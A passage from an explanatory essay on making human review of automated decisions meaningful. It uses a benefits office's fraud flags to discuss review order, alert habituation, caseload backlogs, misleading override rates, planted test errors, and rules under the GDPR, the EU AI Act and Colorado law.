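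California's Department of State Hospitals, where DiCiro and Sreenivasan work, already does part of this. When its evaluators assess whether certain prisoners with mental disorders should stay in hospital after their sentences, it hides the prison system's opinion from them. It also doesn't tell them when a case is attracting publicity or the attention of senior officials.

A benefits office could adapt the method to its fraud flags:

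1. The caseworker sees the earnings records and the claimant's factual explanation, without a name, photograph or address, and records a provisional decision.
2. The caseworker sees the tool's flag and the records behind it, and notes any change.
3. The caseworker sees the remaining personal details, or speaks to the claimant, and makes the final decision, giving a reason if it differs from the last one.

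This differs in one respect from the forensic version, in which the examiner usually reads people's own accounts late because they are subjective. When a case is flagged for fraud, a statement like "that isn't my employer" may be the most useful sentence in the file. A caseworker who reads it only after recording a decision may look for reasons to dismiss it. It makes more sense to show the statement early, so the caseworker can check it against the records, and hold back only the details that reveal who made it.

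The last step keeps some of what people value in a personal decision. Someone facing eviction gets to speak to the caseworker who will decide, as defenders of recognition respect would want. The caseworker has already written down what they would have done without that conversation, so its influence is easier to see.

Those records would let the office measure how learning a claimant's identity affects its decisions. Suppose caseworkers change 60 of 1,000 decisions after seeing names and photographs but before hearing any new facts. If 50 of those changes favour white claimants, who make up half the queue, the office has good reason to suspect prejudice and could stop showing the photographs. California's race-blind charging law creates similar records for prosecutors, but only when the second review reverses the first.

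DiCiro and Sreenivasan acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to large, disorderly files. Some defendants have decades of treatment records, and there may be no order that reliably puts the least biasing pages first. Material that seems objective can also be biased, as when an arrest record reflects where the police chose to patrol. They also say methods for reducing bias in their field are still at an early stage. They cite a review of 22 studies of bias among forensic psychologists, fewer than a third of which addressed how to reduce it.

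The office also needs a clerk or reliable software to mask the names, because a caseworker who removes them has already seen them. Even with the names masked, a caseworker in a small town may recognise a claimant from the employer and the dates alone. Caseworkers may also rush any of the stages. One with 40 files to finish could enter a careless first answer just to unlock the next screen, and the office would then be comparing the final decision with a guess.

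## Does friction still work under a full caseload, and can the law require it?

Researchers rarely see such rushed answers in experiments, because participants meet each new step only a few dozen times. If two caseworkers share the benefits office's 1,000 flags a month, each will meet the same step 6,000 times a year. After that many repetitions, they will know the quickest way past it, and a growing queue will give them a reason to use it.

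### Habituation

Habituation is the fading of attention to something seen repeatedly. Even diligent people habituate, because the brain generally responds less to a repeated signal that has had no consequences. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tracked habituation over days and weeks in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. In their first experiment, they recorded the brain activity and eye movements of people viewing computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell as the warnings repeated and recovered at least partly between days.

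In the second experiment, people installed apps on their phones for three weeks and saw warnings about what each app could access. They heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed, but warnings that kept changing in appearance lost much less of their effect. An office could do the same by changing the question on its form, asking about the earnings record one week and the address the next. But variety only gets caseworkers to read the question. A caseworker who answers 40 new questions and never finds a mistake will still learn that they aren't worth much effort.

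Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts in hospital software. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined more than 157,000 alerts. Clinicians overrode about half of them, and the researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate.

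Clinicians may ignore alerts because the alerts are useless, or because they have stopped noticing even the useful ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these explanations in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*. Clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by about 30 percent with each additional reminder during a visit, and fell further when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But the researchers found no decline over time for one newly introduced alert. The antibiotic justification prompt, which doctors saw only when they ordered a drug that the guidelines advised against, was also still reducing prescriptions after 18 months. A prompt that appears rarely, and usually for a good reason, may therefore stay effective much longer than one attached to every case.

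People who supervise AI agents now face a similar stream of requests for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many seem to have switched from approving every step to intervening occasionally. That can be sensible for a programmer, who can test the code and undo a change, but a caseworker who mistakenly approves ending someone's rent support may never find out about the error.

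*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people did short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six that were deliberately harder to use. One showed its answer only while the user held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard, and another hid the answer again after 15 seconds. All six increased workload and the time people took, and made people feel more ownership of what they wrote. Effects on memory were less consistent. People changed how they worked to suit each obstacle, and some of their effort went into managing the interface instead of writing. Before the experiment, the researchers had found that users could easily get round a minimum length for requests by padding, so they added a check for repeated text. The tasks were too short to show whether any benefit would last through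 a month of daily use.

### How a backlog changes the review

Five extra minutes on each of 1,000 claims a month adds about 83 staff hours, or half of a full-time job. Whether the office can absorb this depends on how much spare time its staff have.

Suppose the two caseworkers have a total of 280 hours a month for reviews, and each review takes 15 minutes. They can handle 1,120 claims a month, more than the 1,000 that arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, with claims arriving at random, the average number in the office is u / (1 − u), where u is arrivals divided by capacity. Here that average is about 8 claims. Adding a one-minute step to each review would cut capacity to 1,050 and raise the average to about 20, which is still less than a day's work.

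The five-minute step cuts capacity to 840 claims a month, and the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing, by 160 claims every month. After a year, 1,920 claims are waiting, and a new one waits more than two months before anyone opens it, which harms people who need an answer.

To stop the backlog growing, staff must cut the average review to 16.8 minutes (280 hours divided by 1,000 claims). They could cut the new step from 5 minutes to 1.8. But if the software enforces the full 5 minutes with a countdown or a long form, they have to cut the time for reading the file and phoning the claimant from 15 minutes to 11.8. A compulsory step can then displace the checks that were catching errors. This effect doesn't show up in short experiments, because participants don't have to make up the time during the rest of their working day.

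Individual caseworkers feel the pressure before the office does, because those who do the step properly close fewer cases than colleagues who don't, and many managers count closed cases. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, describes the same habit in recruitment. In 20 years in the industry, Staney could not remember anyone asking recruiters to show how they had decided on a candidate, though employers had always tracked how fast they worked. Employers also bought AI tools to help recruiters get through candidates faster, and many have since planned their staffing around that speed.

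The office in this example has 30 spare hours a month, enough for the five-minute step on 360 claims. A manager who can't hire would do better to require the step only on the 360 claims with the most at stake than on all 1,000, where staff would rush it.

### Measuring whether a review is real

Software already records how long each case stays open on the screen. A very short time can show that a case wasn't properly reviewed, because nobody can read a ten-page file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim. A long time is much weaker evidence and can't confirm that a review took place, since a caseworker can open a file and leave the desk.

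The override rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers reject, is just as easy to collect and easier to misread. In terms of the tool's error rate e, the catch rate c and the false override rate f, it is

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Very different reviewers can produce the same number. Each of these three offices overrides 30 of its 1,000 flags.

| Office | Wrong flags | Wrong flags overridden | Right flags overridden | Override rate |
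|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful caseworkers | 30 | 30 | 0 | 3% |
| Weaker tool, caseworkers who override only when certain | 100 | 30 | 0 | 3% |
| Weaker tool, caseworkers who override at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 3% |

Caseworkers in the first office catch every error, while those in the third catch almost none. A regulator therefore can't tell from a low override rate alone whether anyone is checking. A high rate isn't strong evidence of checking either, since the bail judges often overruled their tool and most of them did it badly. If a regulator treated 3 percent as suspicious, the easiest way for the third office to look better would be to override more flags at random.

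To find the catch rate, somebody has to know which recommendations are wrong. An office can arrange this by planting errors.

### Fake bombs in real bags

Airports do this with threat image projection. While a security officer checks X-ray images of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb. A message then tells the officer that the threat was artificial and whether they caught it. Over months, these results produce a catch rate for each officer under ordinary working conditions, including at the end of a long shift.

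Planting threats may also improve performance, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Later work found that newly trained American airport officers also missed more targets when they were rare. Planted threats make targets more common, and an officer who has recently missed one has a reason to look carefully.

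A benefits office could take closed claims whose flags had proved wrong, change the names and put them back in the queue with the tool's original flag. It would have to plant correct flags as well, because nobody yet knows which of this month's real flags are right. Airports don't have this problem because nearly every real bag is harmless, so managers can treat almost any real bag an officer stops as a false alarm. A supervisor at the benefits office would also have to stop the planted cases before a letter went out.

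With 20 wrong flags planted in a month, an office whose true catch rate is 30 percent would usually catch between 2 and 10 of them, so one month's result is a poor estimate of that rate. After a year and 240 planted errors, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. For 240 planted correct flags and a false override rate of 5 percent, it is about 3 points. Across 900 real flags, 3 points is 27 claims, enough to change the conclusion about whether the reviews make the office more accurate.

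The method's weakness is that it measures only the kinds of error that somebody has thought to plant. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover agents had got mock weapons or explosives past American airport security in 67 of 70 tests. The agents carried the items through checkpoints in person, which also tests searches and body scanners, so screeners could have done well on projected images and still failed these tests. The problem is harder for a benefits office, which can plant only errors it has already discovered, often because a claimant appealed. Those may be easier to see than the errors nobody noticed. Planted claims also have no real claimant for a caseworker to phone, so they measure how well caseworkers read files and may miss the benefit of asking someone a question.

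Planted errors may also just make caseworkers warier, so the office should look for a rise in false overrides before crediting the method with an improvement. If managers use the results to punish individuals, caseworkers will have a strong reason to learn what the planted claims look like and warn each other.

### Article 22 and the Uber drivers

Lawmakers have mostly regulated whether a person reviews a decision, and left courts to judge the quality of the review. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are needed for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception still has to let the person obtain human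 intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a person who just clicks to approve. Europe's data protection authorities reject that in their guidelines, which call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when choosing whether to grant a contract. A bank employee's signature at the end therefore does not necessarily take the process outside Article 22.

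In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber argued that people had made the decisions. It had told a lower court that two members of its risk team had to agree on each dismissal, something like a two-person rule, and that court had accepted this as human involvement. The appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that its staff's part in the decisions was much more than symbolic.

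In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros after finding that no human was involved in decisions to suspend or remove drivers. It also penalised Uber for not properly telling drivers about these decisions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes the systems, which Uber used between 2018 and 2022 to track driving behaviour and customer ratings. When they flagged suspected fraud, software temporarily deactivated the driver's account, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in such decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

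The fine gives companies a strong reason not to remove the reviewer altogether, but it doesn't help them work out how much review is enough. Drivers also waited six years for the decision. The French regulator received the complaint in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), and the practices had ended four years before it decided the case.

Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, suggests that companies check whether their reviewers can reach a different outcome, can see why a person was flagged, and have the time, training and standing to disagree. These are sensible conditions for a real review. Hennis also wants reviewers to override the system often enough to prove that they can, but the three offices with identical override rates show that this would prove little.

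### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains a more detailed duty of human oversight. It was postponed and now applies from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. A company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must suit the risks and the setting. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies someone from biometric data.

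The article does not require a pause, a written reason or a minimum time per case. A supplier could add a login message reminding caseworkers that people tend to trust software too much, and claim to have dealt with automation bias. Caseworkers would stop noticing the message within weeks. Even those who stayed aware of the bias might not catch more errors, because they still would not know which flags were wrong.

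The supplier also doesn't control the caseload. Article 26 of the Act requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court could decide that support includes enough time, but the article doesn't mention time. If support doesn't include time, an office could buy a well-designed tool, train its staff and still give each of them 80 cases a day.

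### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has addressed time directly. Its law on automated decisions, SB26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and public benefits. The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026.

Under the adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, the state presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it ranked, scored, classified or made a recommendation about a person, and the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided had expertise in the subject, had the authority to carry out their own review, independently analysed substantial information other than the output, and "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so. Evidence that the employer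 departed from the tool's output also counts.

In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer could not rebut it if the manager had just hired the first name on a ranked list.

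This is a better test than asking whether a human made the final decision, because it puts the burden of proof on the employer, which has the records, and makes an impossible caseload legally relevant. If a recruiter had an hour to read 200 applications, the employer would struggle to show that 18 seconds each was reasonable. The wording may also encourage decide-first designs, since a score that nobody opens until after the final decision falls outside the presumption. This exclusion would not cover a recruiter who records a first answer, sees the score and is then free to change the answer.

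Evidence that people have overridden the tool is the weakest item on the list. A few overrides are easy to produce, and they are impossible to interpret without knowing whether they were right. The presumption also determines only whether the law covers the tool. Rebutting it frees the employer from the law's duties but doesn't show that the decision was accurate or fair.

If the law does cover the tool, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a person to review the decision. The employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to finish the review, and AI may not assist the reviewer. Reviewing only on request saves time, and it also makes reversals more likely to be correct, because people who know that a decision is wrong are more likely to object. In the earlier example, caseworkers reviewing every flag without the tool would override 60 of the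 100 wrong flags and 180 of the 900 right ones, so only a quarter of their overrides would be correct. If 30 of the wrongly flagged claimants and 45 of the others asked for a review, the same caseworkers would reverse 18 wrong flags and 9 right ones, so two-thirds of the reversals would be correct. However, the other 70 wrongly flagged claimants would get no review.

The right to a review applies only as far as a review is commercially reasonable. The law itself doesn't define that phrase, according to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), but PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules set out when a company may decline a request. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, notes in *Colorado amends its artificial intelligence law* that a tool may not be worth buying if the employer must also run a parallel human process,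 and that employers could reasonably use this to argue against having to provide one. If courts accept that argument, the employers that saved the most by cutting reviewers will have the strongest case for not providing reviews.

Even the explanation can hide a poor review. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), include a sample letter to a student with the statement that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". This would be equally true whether the reviewer spent 20 minutes on the file or two seconds clicking a button.

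Businesses object that the rules cover too much and take effect too soon. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) said the state had not estimated what compliance would cost and asked for at least 12 months after publication of the final rules. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) wanted an exemption for general-purpose tools when a person keeps full authority over the decision. The cost complaint is fair, because 83 hours a month is a real expense for a small office. The exemption would undo the rules' main advance, because nearly every employer can say that its recruiters have full authority.

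California's rules, which take effect on the same day, are closer to what CCIA wants. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool is exempt if the reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer can therefore avoid the rules by providing such a reviewer, even if the tool's score strongly influences that person.

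Nobody yet knows how Colorado's approach will work. Staney notes that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December, and that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and only after giving companies 60 days to fix a violation. A court has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules in a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### Requiring a step or requiring a result

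A law can require an office to add a step, such as a second signature or a written reason, or to show that its reviewers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a similar choice for the auditors who will have to apply Article 14. They can use a checklist of items such as whether overseers have had training and whether there is a stop button, or they can run an empirical test, watching overseers at work for a set period and counting how many bad outputs the overseers notice and correctly override.

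Checklists are cheap and quick, and an employer can find out in advance whether it complies, which matters most to small firms without a legal department. But an office can satisfy every item even if nobody there catches any errors. Langer and colleagues also see no natural end to the list, because an auditor could keep adding requirements about skills, working hours or shift length. Without firm standards, an organisation can claim afterwards that whatever it did was the best possible arrangement.

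A claimant can tell when a caseworker has skipped a required step, such as phoning them or giving a reason, and a court can rule on that single case. Statistics lack this advantage, because an office's 40 percent catch rate doesn't show whether the caseworker read a particular claimant's file.

Testing for results would expose offices that complete the steps only as a formality, and would let better-run offices drop steps that don't help. Ben Green wants agencies to do something similar before they adopt a tool. Langer and colleagues object mainly to the expense. Good tests need people trained in research methods, results from one setting may not apply in another, and an office might have to repeat the test whenever its software or staff change. Some harms also have no agreed right answer to test against. Definitions of fairness conflict, for example, so an auditor would have to choose one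 before counting errors.

Testing the friction would take less time than the friction itself. If the office planted 40 claims a month, half of them with wrong flags, caseworkers would spend about 120 hours a year on them at 15 minutes each. If each claim also took half an hour to prepare, the total would be 360 hours. The five-minute step takes 1,000 hours a year, and without a test the office would not know whether those hours achieved anything. A firm that hires six people a year could never plant enough applications to learn much, so the tool's supplier or a regulator would have to pool results from many firms. The firm would still need to show that its own recruiters had as much time as those in the test.

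Requiring offices to meet a target would also encourage cheating. An office could choose obvious errors to plant if the choice were left to it. If it had to report only its catch rate, it could raise that rate by overriding the tool every time. Someone independent would have to supply the cases, and the office would also have to report how often it overrode the tool when the tool was right.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running an empirical test where a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as it would for an office with trained staff, a stop button and 80 cases a day. It would be safer to choose offices for testing based on how much harm their mistakes could do, and to add a few at random, including some with perfect checklists.
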